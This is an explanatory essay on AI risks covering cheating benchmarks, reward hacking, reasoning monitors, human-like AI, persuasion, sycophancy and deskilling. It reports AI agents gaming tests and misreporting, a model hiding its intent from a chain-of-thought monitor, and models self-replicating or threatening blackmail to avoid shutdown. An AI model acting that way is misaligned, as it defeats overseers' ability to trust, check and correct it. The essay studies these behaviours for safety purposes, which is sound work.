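Many developers see specification gaming as an engineering fault they can correct, and they can point to their newer models as evidence. OpenAI says that changes to its training data and to its grading during reinforcement learning made GPT-6 Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its permissions. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI reported these results about its own model, but outsiders have also begun to run tests.

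One of these is CheatBench, from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Each task gives an agent an assignment to complete honestly and leaves a clue to a shortcut. In one, the agent has to work out from visual clues where someone took a photograph, and the picture's hidden data point to a file with the coordinates. The agent is counted as cheating if it tries to read the file, but not if it only notices the clue. Phan and colleagues tested nine agents in ten categories and found average rates from 11 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 per cent for Grok 4.7. These averages are not purely rates of cheating, because one category measures how far a model shifts its estimates towards the user's opinion.

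Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests AI systems for security and safety, published a second set of results in December. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. According to the press release, GPT-6 Astra is in a group with cheating rates between 0.7 and 9.5 per cent. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists figures for other models.

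| Model | CheatBench | Gray Swan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 4.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 9.5% or less |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 50.9% |

The wide range supports the developers' case. All these models come from companies that train for high performance, so that training doesn't inevitably lead to frequent cheating. But Astra's two results are too far apart for either to be taken as its general rate of cheating. Phan and colleagues say a low score on CheatBench shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities to cheat that they planted.

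The software around a model also affects how often it cheats. Averaged over nine categories, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 42 per cent of cases with Meta's own harness and in 97 per cent with a general one. A company that chose this model for its record in one setting could get very different behaviour in another.

Telling an agent to do its own work often reduces cheating, but Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more after this reminder. Agents that mentioned they might be in an honesty test did not cheat less. After seven rejected designs in a protein design task, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's work because using it would misrepresent its own abilities, but it opened the colleague's file in its next step.

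More capable agents can find more ways to cheat, so the problem does not simply fade as models improve. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two models from 2025, found fewer of the planted clues than three newer models and acted on fewer of those they found. The trend is uneven, however, since GPT-5 cheated on 95 per cent of the creative writing tasks and Astra on 35 per cent.

A model that learns to cheat may also learn other bad behaviour. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers gave a model hints about how to manipulate rewards, then trained it on real programming tasks. The model learned to cheat, but it also began to hide its aims and sabotage code for safety research, although nobody had trained it to do either. Training with human feedback made it behave well in conversation but not in programming.

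The researchers had more success when they told the model during training that cheating was allowed. It then misbehaved much less in other ways, while strict warnings against cheating made it misbehave more. Their explanation is that a model with permission to cheat does not learn to connect cheating with deceit and sabotage. This remedy limits the other misbehavior but does not improve the reward. The researchers had also given the model hints about cheating, so the experiment can't show how often ordinary training would produce the same result.

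Monitoring has a similar limit. A person who watched the boat for a minute could see that something was wrong, but nobody can check every line of a long program that way. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that a second language model can often catch cheating by reading the first one's written reasoning, where the plan may be spelled out. When OpenAI added a penalty for reasoning about cheating to a model's reward, the model learned to hide its intent and most of the misbehaviour continued.

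METR drew some reassurance from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehaviour. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. Similarly, Astra's lower number of flags could mean that it behaves better or that it hides more. Tests with planted shortcuts help because the tester knows where the shortcut is and can check, without relying on what the agent writes, whether the agent takes it.

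### Aims, access and haste

The CoastRunners agent, which had no customers and acted only within its game, failed because it optimised a proxy. A careful laboratory with no interest in profit could therefore have the same problem. Other research aims also depend on proxies. For example, assistants that learn from human ratings may learn to flatter. Task-performance research is especially exposed because it involves searching so hard for high scores, and because training on answers that a program can check rewards anything that passes the check.

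A task-performance researcher can fairly object that the boat failed at its task, which was to win a race, because it never finished one. On this view, pursuing task performance is a sound aim, and specification gaming calls for a better definition of performance. The objection holds for boat races, where anyone can say what winning means, but it helps less with a task such as running a hospital ward, where people disagree about the goal and nobody can write all of it into a scoring rule.

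How much harm a system can do depends on what it can reach. Without a route to the outside world, the agents at OpenAI could have spoiled their own test results but could not have attacked Hugging Face. The attack happened before release, so it did not require wide public access. It took many agents with powerful tools, working on a hacking task with reduced safeguards.

Wide deployment adds different risks, because customers give a system many more tasks than its developer can test, and often cannot tell a finished job from one that only looks finished. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* mentions an agent that used an image generator to fake a three-dimensional rendering. A company under commercial pressure makes this worse if it rushes out a product before finding such faults, or gives an agent more access than the job needs because tighter limits would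 slow it down. The investigation of the Hugging Face incident did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, so it could not establish whether haste played a part.

A developer can partly separate the effects of training from those of access to outside systems by running the same model on the same tasks with and without that access. If the model looked for shortcuts equally often in both cases, its training would be the more likely source of the behaviour, and the access would explain only the damage the shortcuts caused.

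### The Turing Trap

Suppose the first hospital team avoids all these problems. Its program finds every case of the disease, orders no needless tests and costs very little. The hospital may then need fewer doctors to make diagnoses, a risk that arises because the program does what its designers wanted.

In his 2022 essay *The Turing Trap*, the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued that too many researchers and companies try to build machines that match what people already do. A machine that succeeds becomes a substitute for workers, who then lose bargaining power. The title refers to Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation.

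Suppose a worker's output brings a firm 100 a day and the firm can't get it any other way. She can turn down a wage of 30 with some hope of a better offer. Once a machine can do the same work for 20, the firm has no reason to pay her more than that, however valuable the output is. But if the machine instead raises her output from 100 to 150 and produces nothing without her, she can still refuse to work and ask for a share of the extra 50.

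Brynjolfsson calls this a trap because economic and political power go together. The machines' owners gain influence, and people who have lost their bargaining power can do little to change the arrangement. He also thinks the incentives to automate are too strong. Engineers find it easier to copy an existing job than to invent a new one, managers can see the wages they would save, and American law taxes income from work more heavily than income from capital.

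Brynjolfsson illustrated what automation alone would miss by imagining that Daedalus, the inventor in Greek myth, had built machines to do all the work of his day. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, pots and tunics, but no vaccines or aircraft. Most of the gains since then have come from doing things that nobody could do before.

Brynjolfsson used "human-like" AI to mean AI that matches human abilities, however it works internally. A program that diagnoses patients can replace a doctor whether or not it reasons like one. His warning therefore applies more to task-performance research than to research on human-like cognition.

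The distinction between replacing workers and helping them is also less clear than the argument requires. If an AI tool lets each translator handle twice as many pages, an agency with the same amount of work needs half as many translators, even though the tool only helped them. If lower prices bring in three times as much work, the agency has to hire more. The effect on jobs depends on how much more customers buy as well as on what the designer intended. Workers' bargaining power depends on who else can use the tool, because a beginner with a good tool may be able to replace an expert.

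### Young workers in exposed jobs

Brynjolfsson has since looked for such effects in American payroll records, with Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, their 2025 paper, found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, while older workers in the same occupations had kept their jobs. The falls were concentrated where people mainly used AI to automate work, and were largely absent where they mainly used it for help. Their August 2026 update, whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, reported that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19 per cent below that of their peers.

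These results support one part of the Turing Trap. If AI is the cause, it is replacing some beginners where people use it as a substitute. The results do not yet show the loss of bargaining power that Brynjolfsson predicted. The 2025 paper found little effect on pay, and experienced workers were not losing their jobs. If this is because they know things that are hard to learn from text, their position could weaken as systems improve. Replacing beginners could also harm firms later by leaving them with fewer experienced staff in the 2030s.

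Agents are becoming better substitutes for human workers, but they still fail at most jobs. IT Brew reports that in 2025 the best agent could complete only 2.5 per cent of a set of freelance projects. A year later, the best agents did passable work on about a fifth of them. A client who needs reliable results has to check the other four-fifths or hire a person.

Remote work, instead of AI, could explain the gap among young workers. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI can also be done from home. Beginners learn by watching colleagues and asking questions, which is harder at a distance, so firms with remote staff may prefer to hire experienced workers. That would reduce hiring of young programmers even if AI had no effect.

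The 2025 paper tested the remote work explanation by leaving out occupations that people can do from home, and the fall among young workers remained. Remote work is unlikely to be the whole explanation, although this check also removes programming and many other highly exposed jobs. The researchers also compared workers within the same firm, so a bad year at particular companies can't account for the gap. But that comparison doesn't rule out remote work, which could lead a firm to hire fewer beginners in only some occupations.

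The timing points to AI more than remote work as the cause, since remote work spread in 2020 and the gap opened after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. That evidence is not decisive either, because technology companies hired heavily in 2021, which could have hidden an earlier effect of remote work, and cut back as interest rates rose in 2022. A stronger test would compare firms with the same rules on working from home but different use of AI. If AI is the main cause, the firms that use it most should have cut hiring of beginners most.

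## Is a more human-like system safer?

The boat in CoastRunners scored points in a way that OpenAI had not expected and few human racers would have chosen. Some researchers think a system with a more human-like mind would surprise people less often. Others reply that people lie, hold prejudices and seek power, and that a machine that resembled them might do the same.

### Three kinds of likeness

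A diagnosis program could resemble a doctor in its processing, its behaviour or its manner. If it resembles her in processing, its internal representations are similar for illnesses that she considers closely related. If it resembles her in behaviour, it gives the answers she would give, including the wrong ones. If it resembles her in manner, it prefaces the result with "I'm sorry, this must be worrying".

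A program can be human-like in one way but not in others. Maia predicts amateur chess moves with the same kind of network as a superhuman program, so its behaviour is poor evidence that it thinks as amateurs do. A telephone menu with a recorded voice is human-like only in manner. A program's processing can also be only partly human-like. *MAME*, a study of how people and image-recognition networks respond to altered pictures, found that the two matched well on high-level features but poorly on low-level processing, the early stage that detects edges, for example.

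Anyone who argues that human likeness makes a system safer has to say which kind of likeness they mean. People may find it easier to predict how a system will treat an unfamiliar case if it sorts the world into the same categories they do. A sympathetic voice doesn't help them make such predictions, and may lead them to trust a system they should check.

### Teaching a network which things are alike

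The best evidence for human-like processing comes from image recognition. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that a typical network places two breeds of dog close together but is much worse at capturing broad relations, such as the fact that dogs and fish are both animals. One standard network placed lizards near some plants and fruits because the pictures had similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

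The researchers measured this with an odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three pictures and picks the one that doesn't belong. A network can do the task too. It turns each picture into a list of numbers, and multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives a similarity score S. The probability that pictures i and j belong together, which leaves k as the odd one out, is:

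P(i and j) = e^(Sᵢⱼ) / (e^(Sᵢⱼ) + e^(Sᵢₖ) + e^(Sⱼₖ))

Suppose the pictures show a dog, a fish and a brown sofa. If the network scores the similarity of the dog and fish at 2, the dog and sofa at 1, and the fish and sofa at 0, it picks the sofa as the odd one out with a probability of 67 per cent, the fish with 24 per cent and the dog with 9 per cent.

Human answers are expensive to collect, so the researchers used a few to produce many artificial ones:

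1. They took a large image model and adjusted its lists of numbers to fit human odd-one-out choices among 1,854 objects, including how unsure people were. This model became the teacher.
2. They used the teacher to sort the photographs in ImageNet into groups. They then drew sets of three, two from one group and one from another, and recorded the teacher's probabilities for each set.
3. They trained other networks to reproduce those probabilities, with a penalty for moving too far from their original settings.

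They then tested the networks on new human judgements of three kinds. Guessing would score 33 per cent.

| Judgement | Networks before | Networks after | Agreement among people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Between broad categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| At the edge of a category | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The researchers compared each network's answers with the majority choice, which individuals often don't share, so a network can agree with the majority more often than people agree with one another. The training also changed which cases the networks were unsure about. Before it, their uncertainty on the broad judgements was almost unrelated to how long people hesitated. Afterwards the correlation was about 0.5. That could help a supervisor, since a network that is unsure about the cases people find hard is less likely to be confidently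 wrong about them.

The adjusted networks were also better at ordinary tasks. Their accuracy at learning a category from a single labelled picture improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. On a set of natural photographs that networks tend to misread but people do not, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. In image recognition, a more human-like arrangement of concepts came with fewer strange failures. The experiment did not examine goals or honesty, and an agent could sort animals exactly as people do and still cheat on a test.

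Human likeness is also desirable here only up to a point. In the preprint of the same paper, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that people's judgements contain flaws and contradictions, and may differ between individuals and cultures. Their new test used answers from 473 people, who cannot represent everyone.

Some likeness to humans appears even without training for it. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, compared many networks with different designs, tasks and training data, and found that they had learned a common set of features, which were also the features that best matched scans of human brains. A builder who wants only accuracy may therefore get part of the likeness without aiming for it.

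### Borrowing from the brain

Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, go further and propose using the brain itself as a guide. They point out that people are the only known agents with general intelligence, and usually cooperate and cope with unfamiliar situations. Machines fail in ways that people find baffling. In a well-known kind of attack, someone alters a photograph of a chihuahua too slightly for a person to notice, and a neural network confidently labels the dog a microwave. An agent that lacks human ideas of cause, context and social norms might misread its instructions just as badly.

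They evaluate eight proposals. The most ambitious would simulate a brain cell by cell, or build a virtual animal with a brain and body. Others would train AI systems partly on brain recordings, work out what rewards the brain learns from, or put a system through something like the stages of evolution. Researchers could also improve existing models of human thought, or use neuroscientists' tools to look inside AI systems, which doesn't require the AI to resemble a brain.

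The remaining proposal, and the most concrete, is to build a sensory digital twin, a network trained to predict how an animal's nerve cells respond to what it sees. Once the twin works, researchers can study it to find out what makes animals so hard to fool, and try to copy that into AI. Mineault and colleagues combined results from ten studies to estimate how much recording this would take. Accounting for 80 per cent of the predictable variation in a cell's responses to natural images would take about 3 hours of recording in one visual area of a macaque, 8 hours in the same area of a mouse, and 26 hours in a later area of the macaque's visual system. A single session with common electrodes lasts at most three or four hours, so the 3-hour recording is just about possible today.

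That is still a long way from a safe agent, because predicting how a cell responds to a picture is much easier than predicting what an animal will decide to do. Mineault and colleagues also estimate that the capacity of electrode recording doubles every 5.2 years, while the computation used for AI doubles every 6 to 10 months. Even if the approach is right, companies may build very capable agents before neuroscientists have much to offer them. Mineault and colleagues call for large investments to speed up the recording, and they admit that many of the proposals remain speculative.

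### Which parts of a person to copy

Mineault and colleagues also acknowledge that humans fight wars, favour their own group and fall for manipulation. Even copying an admirable person, such as Gandhi, would not solve the problem, since identical twins can lead very different lives. They propose copying only some features, such as reliable perception and cooperation, and leaving out the known faults. This works only if the good features can function without the bad ones.

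The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gave a reason to think that the useful parts of the brain are separable from the rest, though not in a reassuring way. His 2022 series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, which Mineault and colleagues cite among several "prescient" proposals, divides the brain into two systems. One, which includes the cortex, starts with almost no knowledge and learns from experience. The other, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely a product of evolution. It supplies hunger, pain, curiosity and the social instincts, and so determines which goals the first system learns.

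An engineer could copy the learning system and connect it to any rewards. The resulting machine would reason much as people do but might have goals that no person has ever had. Byrnes expected this to happen by default, because the machine's capability would come from the learning system, and nobody knows how to program compassion or guilt. He described two ways to avoid it. Developers could learn to control the machine's motives directly, or they could work out how human social instincts operate and build them in, perhaps with jealousy reduced or removed. A machine built the second way would have instincts like ours, but its upbringing would still be very different from a human child's.

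Byrnes was writing about a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet, and neuroscientists dispute how much of the brain learns from scratch. His argument applies less directly to language models, which learn human ideas of right and wrong from text without anything like a brainstem. But it undermines the assumption that thinking like a human gives an AI human aims. It also weakens the fear that such an AI would crave status, since a machine without our instincts would not.

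Such a machine might still seek power as a means to some other goal. In *Understanding Cognition-Induced Risks in Agentic AI Systems*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) collect examples from other researchers' tests. In one study, models replicated themselves in more than half of trials. In another, a model learned from company emails that someone planned to shut it down, and it threatened to reveal a manager's personal secrets. Wang and colleagues say that agents like these show "human-like patterns of cognition", but they attribute the behaviour to the pursuit of goals, which doesn't require human instincts. The model may equally have learned blackmail from human stories. Neither test shows which explanation is correct.

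Likeness in behaviour has a different drawback. It makes a system more predictable, but a system that makes the same mistakes as people is bad at catching theirs. Suppose 100 patients have the rare disease and the doctor misses 30 of them. The second hospital team's program, if it works as intended, misses the same 30, so consulting it doesn't help her find any more. Another program also misses 30, but its misses are independent of hers. It will overlook about 9 of the patients she missed, so if she follows up every case that either of them notices, she finds about 91 instead of 70.

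Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, make a similar point about applied AI in general. An autopilot is useful because its attention doesn't wander, and software that helps people resist their biases must not share them. They also doubt that "human intelligence" is a clear enough target, since people differ so widely in memory, imagination and concern for others that there may be no typical mind to copy. They would rather build machines that complement people.

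Dietrich and colleagues do want machines to resemble people in one way, by being good members of a team. They want a machine to recognise when a problem is too hard for it, know whom to ask, understand its teammates' strengths and weaknesses, and care about their goals. They are right that a partner needs some understanding of the people it works with, as the Overcooked experiments showed. But a machine can understand people's weaknesses without caring about their goals, and it is then well placed to exploit those people.

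### Persuasion at superhuman speed

A model of human behavior that can help people can also easily be used against them. In the chess programs, the expector used the same model of weak players to help its partner and to trap its opponents. Psychologists hope to use models like Centaur to test theories, but an advertiser or a fraudster could use an accurate model of human choice to test their messages.

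AI can already influence people a great deal through conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person who tried to persuade them, and rated it again. The AI shifted opinions by 8.2 points more than ordinary people did and by 5.6 more than the best performers in a persuasion tournament. It also beat 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to charity.

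A human-like manner probably explains little of this. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had since received extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a margin of error of less than two points. The AI had won by supplying a large amount of information faster than any person can.

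Earlier work suggests the same. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews experiments in which the amount of factual detail in a model's replies affected persuasion more than the model's size or whether it tailored its message to the individual, though the findings on tailoring conflict. A chatbot can persuade people with mostly accurate claims. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 95.7 per cent of a persuasive chatbot's claims passed an accuracy test, and telling people that it was trying to persuade them reduced its effect.

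Still, whether a human-like manner makes AI more persuasive remains untested. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with people, and fast AI with slow AI, but they did not compare a chatbot that sounded human with an impersonal one that gave the same facts at the same length and speed. A human-like manner might matter more over months of friendly conversation than in a 14-minute chat.

### What happens when a model becomes warmer

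There is better evidence on how changing a model's manner affects its accuracy. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) used GPT-4o to make 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations warmer, instructing it to keep the meaning and the facts. They trained five language models on the rewritten replies, then asked the original and warm versions of each model the same questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

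| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| An expression of admiration or deference | 5.2 |
| An expression of emotion (average) | 8.9 |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief about the answer | 11 |
| A false belief and an expression of emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's summary reports that error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, but the average rise for plain questions was 7.4 points. That is still large compared with the original models' error rates, which ranged from 4 to 35 per cent depending on the task. The average relative increase was about 60 per cent. Error rates rose most when a user was sad or mistaken, which is when a wrong answer from a sympathetic source may be hardest to resist.

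Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from one small model on one test, and they refused harmful requests about as often. They also wrote shorter replies, but a gap of 7 points remained after allowing for length. The researchers also trained "cold" versions of three of the models on the same conversations in a blunt, neutral style. The cold versions' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so retraining alone did not cause the problem. Instructing a model to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

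The models are from 2024, and a company with more elaborate training might avoid the trade-off by rewarding warmth and accuracy together. The result is also weaker evidence about human likeness than it may seem, because the experiment compared two human manners and found that the warmer one led to more mistakes. A curt doctor is just as human as a kind one. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) called warm systems "human-like" in their preprint, but they improved the published version by removing the word from the matching sentences.

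### A human manner that nobody asked for

People wrote most of the text that a language model learns from. They say "I", apologise, make jokes and describe their feelings, so a model that predicts their writing well will do the same unless further training stops it. Further training can also strengthen this tendency if raters prefer a friendly tone. A team that cares only about benchmark scores therefore still ends up with a system that talks like a person.

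The model may learn combinations of habits too. People who want to be kind often soften the truth or avoid contradicting someone. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warm language and inaccurate reassurance go together in human writing, so training a model to use warmer language also makes it give more inaccurate reassurance. They have not shown that this is the cause. If it is, training on examples of people who are both kind and frank, such as skilled therapists, might help.

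Wang and colleagues recommend "depersonalizing" chatbots by making them less emotional and less human in style. In an experiment they cite, machine-like communication made 385 adults feel more distant from the chatbot. But people who feel more distant may not judge its answers any better, and a model can also be wrong or persuasive in a flat tone. The cold versions that Ibrahim and colleagues trained are more encouraging, since they at least showed no consistent loss of accuracy.

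### Apparent consciousness and moral status

A system that talks about its feelings also raises the question of whether it has any. Dietrich and colleagues think the possibility that it does is a reason not to build machines with a human-like psychology. People have wanted to build them for company in the universe, for the challenge, to learn how the mind works, or to do unpleasant jobs. Dietrich and colleagues find none of these reasons good enough, because such a machine could suffer and would probably fear death. They compare building one for the challenge to having a child out of boredom, and building one as a worker to making a slave.

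They reject both the view that AI must be conscious and the more common view that it cannot be. Without claiming that any machine is conscious, they argue that uncertainty is enough to create a moral risk. By their account, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson avoids this conclusion by assuming from the start that AI systems will not be conscious. Their own argument also has a gap. They hope for machine teammates, which would need to care about others, but they don't explain how to give a machine that capacity without also making it able to suffer.

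Wang and colleagues believe that today's language models are not conscious, but they want researchers to watch for early signs of consciousness and developers to avoid giving systems the goal of survival. A model's statements about itself are weak evidence. They cite research in which strengthening or weakening particular patterns inside a model made it report more or fewer experiences of its own. A model trained on human writing will describe feelings whether or not it has them, and one trained never to mention feelings will deny them either way. A less human manner would spare users some confusion, but researchers would still have to look for evidence in the system's internal processing, and they do not yet agree on what would count.

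## Does an AI assistant leave people in control?

The third hospital team addresses fears about what an AI system might do by having its program only advise and leaving the decision to the doctor. Researchers who build assistive systems say this arrangement lets a person catch the machine's errors and keeps somebody responsible for the result, as Shneiderman argues in Issues in Science and Technology.

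A hospital can hold a doctor responsible for a program's mistake that she had no real chance of catching. She has to notice the mistake, be able to correct it, and have the time and a reason to do so. Suppose the program makes 100 errors in a year. If she notices 60 per cent of them, knows the right answer to 80 per cent of those, and has time to act on 75 per cent of the ones she can correct, she corrects 36. The other 64 get through, even though none of these percentages looks alarming by itself.

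### Drivers who stopped watching the road

Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the car in front. It is a driver-assistance system, and Tesla tells drivers to watch the road and be ready to take over, but some have treated it as a self-driving car. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating in 2021 after Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. It published its findings in April 2024.

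NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes, set aside those with too little information or another explanation, and analysed the remaining 467. In 211 of these, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle even though an attentive driver would have had time to avoid it or reduce the impact. NHTSA could estimate how long the hazard had been visible in 109 crashes. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for at least ten in 19. In five seconds, a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 140 metres. These drivers presumably knew how to brake and had time to, but they weren't watching.

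NHTSA linked drivers' misuse of Tesla's Autopilot to at least 13 fatal crashes. It concluded that Tesla did too little to keep drivers attentive, and that the name "Autopilot" might make them expect too much. Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add stronger warnings. NHTSA then opened another inquiry into whether the warnings were enough, because cars that had them were still crashing. The first investigation looked only at crashes, so it can't show how often attentive drivers corrected Autopilot in time, or whether people crash more with it than without it.

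Doctors' attention to AI alerts may fade over the day. In a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that may turn into cancer. Some hospitals use AI software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* analysed 1,700 procedures at a Montreal hospital. With AI, doctors found adenomas in 49.9 per cent of their first three patients of the day but only 39.9 per cent of later ones. Without AI, the rate stayed at about 40 per cent all day. Tiredness from repeated alerts is a plausible explanation, but the comparison can't prove it.

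People can also reasonably choose not to check an assistant's work. If an assistant makes a mistake in one letter out of 100 and each letter takes five minutes to check, a person spends more than eight hours for every mistake she finds. That may be worthwhile for prescriptions but not for party invitations. As the system improves, each mistake takes longer to find, so people have less reason to check even as they hand over more important work.

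Alp Sungu studied 193 teachers at a chain of private schools in Turkey. He says in FutureEd that teachers may be using AI to produce homework and lesson plans "with very minimal interaction", and that the results are not good enough. His study is a draft that has not yet appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

### Colonoscopy after doctors got used to AI

A doctor who relies on AI for months may also get worse at looking for adenomas without it. Budzyń and colleagues published the first direct evidence of this in 2025, and the gastroenterologist Margaret Zhou assesses that evidence in a review for other specialists (Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*).

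Four centres in Poland introduced AI detection in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the introduction. Doctors found an adenoma or cancer in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 experienced doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

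The comparison was not randomised, and the patients differed between the two periods. The later group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, which should have raised the detection rate, but other differences may have lowered it. Zhou also notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which affects how much they find. Doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about equally often in both periods. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that using AI had made doctors perform worse without it, and suggests seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

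A Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. It measured the share of procedures in which a doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across (polyps are growths that may or may not be adenomas).

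| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | not measured | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI, but neither group's rate without AI changed significantly from the first phase to the last. The Polish doctors were still using AI with other patients when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. But a hospital that keeps using AI would still face the loss, and it needs the doctor's own skill whenever the software misses something. The Norwegian trial could also have missed a modest change, because three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer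 colonoscopies in the last phase.

Even if the Polish loss is real, AI may still do more good than harm. Zhou cites a combined analysis of 44 trials in which AI raised the detection rate from 36.7 to 44.7 per cent. A doctor who gained 8 points with AI and lost 6 without it would find adenomas in more patients overall if she used AI for more than 43 per cent of her patients. But Budzyń and colleagues wondered whether the doctors in such trials had also got worse at working without AI, which would make its benefit look larger than it is.

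### Pupils who lost their AI tutor

Unlike an experienced doctor, who already has a skill to lose, a pupil who relies on AI may never acquire one. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, then the pupils practised on their own and took an exam on similar problems without help.

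The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. Some pupils had only their books and notes. Others also had GPT Base, which worked much like ChatGPT. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same language model but was given the teachers' solutions, a list of common mistakes, and instructions to give hints instead of answers. The table shows the estimated average scores.

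| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Books and notes | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

The pupils with GPT Base did 48 per cent better than the control group in practice and 17 per cent worse in the exam, but they did not think they had learned less. The GPT Tutor pupils did no better in the exam than the control group but believed they had. Both groups therefore misjudged whether the assistant was helping them learn.

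The lower exam scores may be due to pupils copying solutions without working through them, as their most common message was "What is the answer?" The AI's mistakes do not seem to be the main reason. GPT Base answered the practice problems correctly only 51 per cent of the time, but its reasoning errors made no clear difference to how pupils did on the matching exam questions. The laptops do not explain the lower scores either, because the GPT Tutor pupils had them too.

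The experiment took place in one school with a 2023 model. The pupils took the exam straight after practising, so the results don't show how long the gap lasted. Later studies found similar effects. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people, including tasks in maths and reading. People did better while they had AI, but afterwards they did worse without it and gave up more often. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with a commercial learning platform and finds that AI reduced both study time and learning.

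An American experiment found the opposite. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. They let a randomly chosen half use AI. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, those students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 per cent. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead.

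How the students used AI probably explains much of the difference from the Turkish result. Among those who used it, 61 per cent worked with it, mainly by asking it to explain things, and only 9 per cent had it do the work for them. That 9 per cent wrote essays 1.5 standard deviations better than the control group's in the first session, but no better than the control group's a week later, when everyone wrote without AI. The group probably had fewer than ten students, and they had chosen to work that way, so the result is only suggestive. The set study period may also matter, because students with AI spent about as long on the task as the others, and most used the full 35 minutes. With ordinary homework, people may be tempted to use AI to finish early.

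### Assistants that agree too readily

A person who has the skill to spot an error still needs a reason to look for one. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy, can take that reason away. If a doctor suggests the wrong diagnosis and the assistant's reply praises it, she is less likely to check it again.

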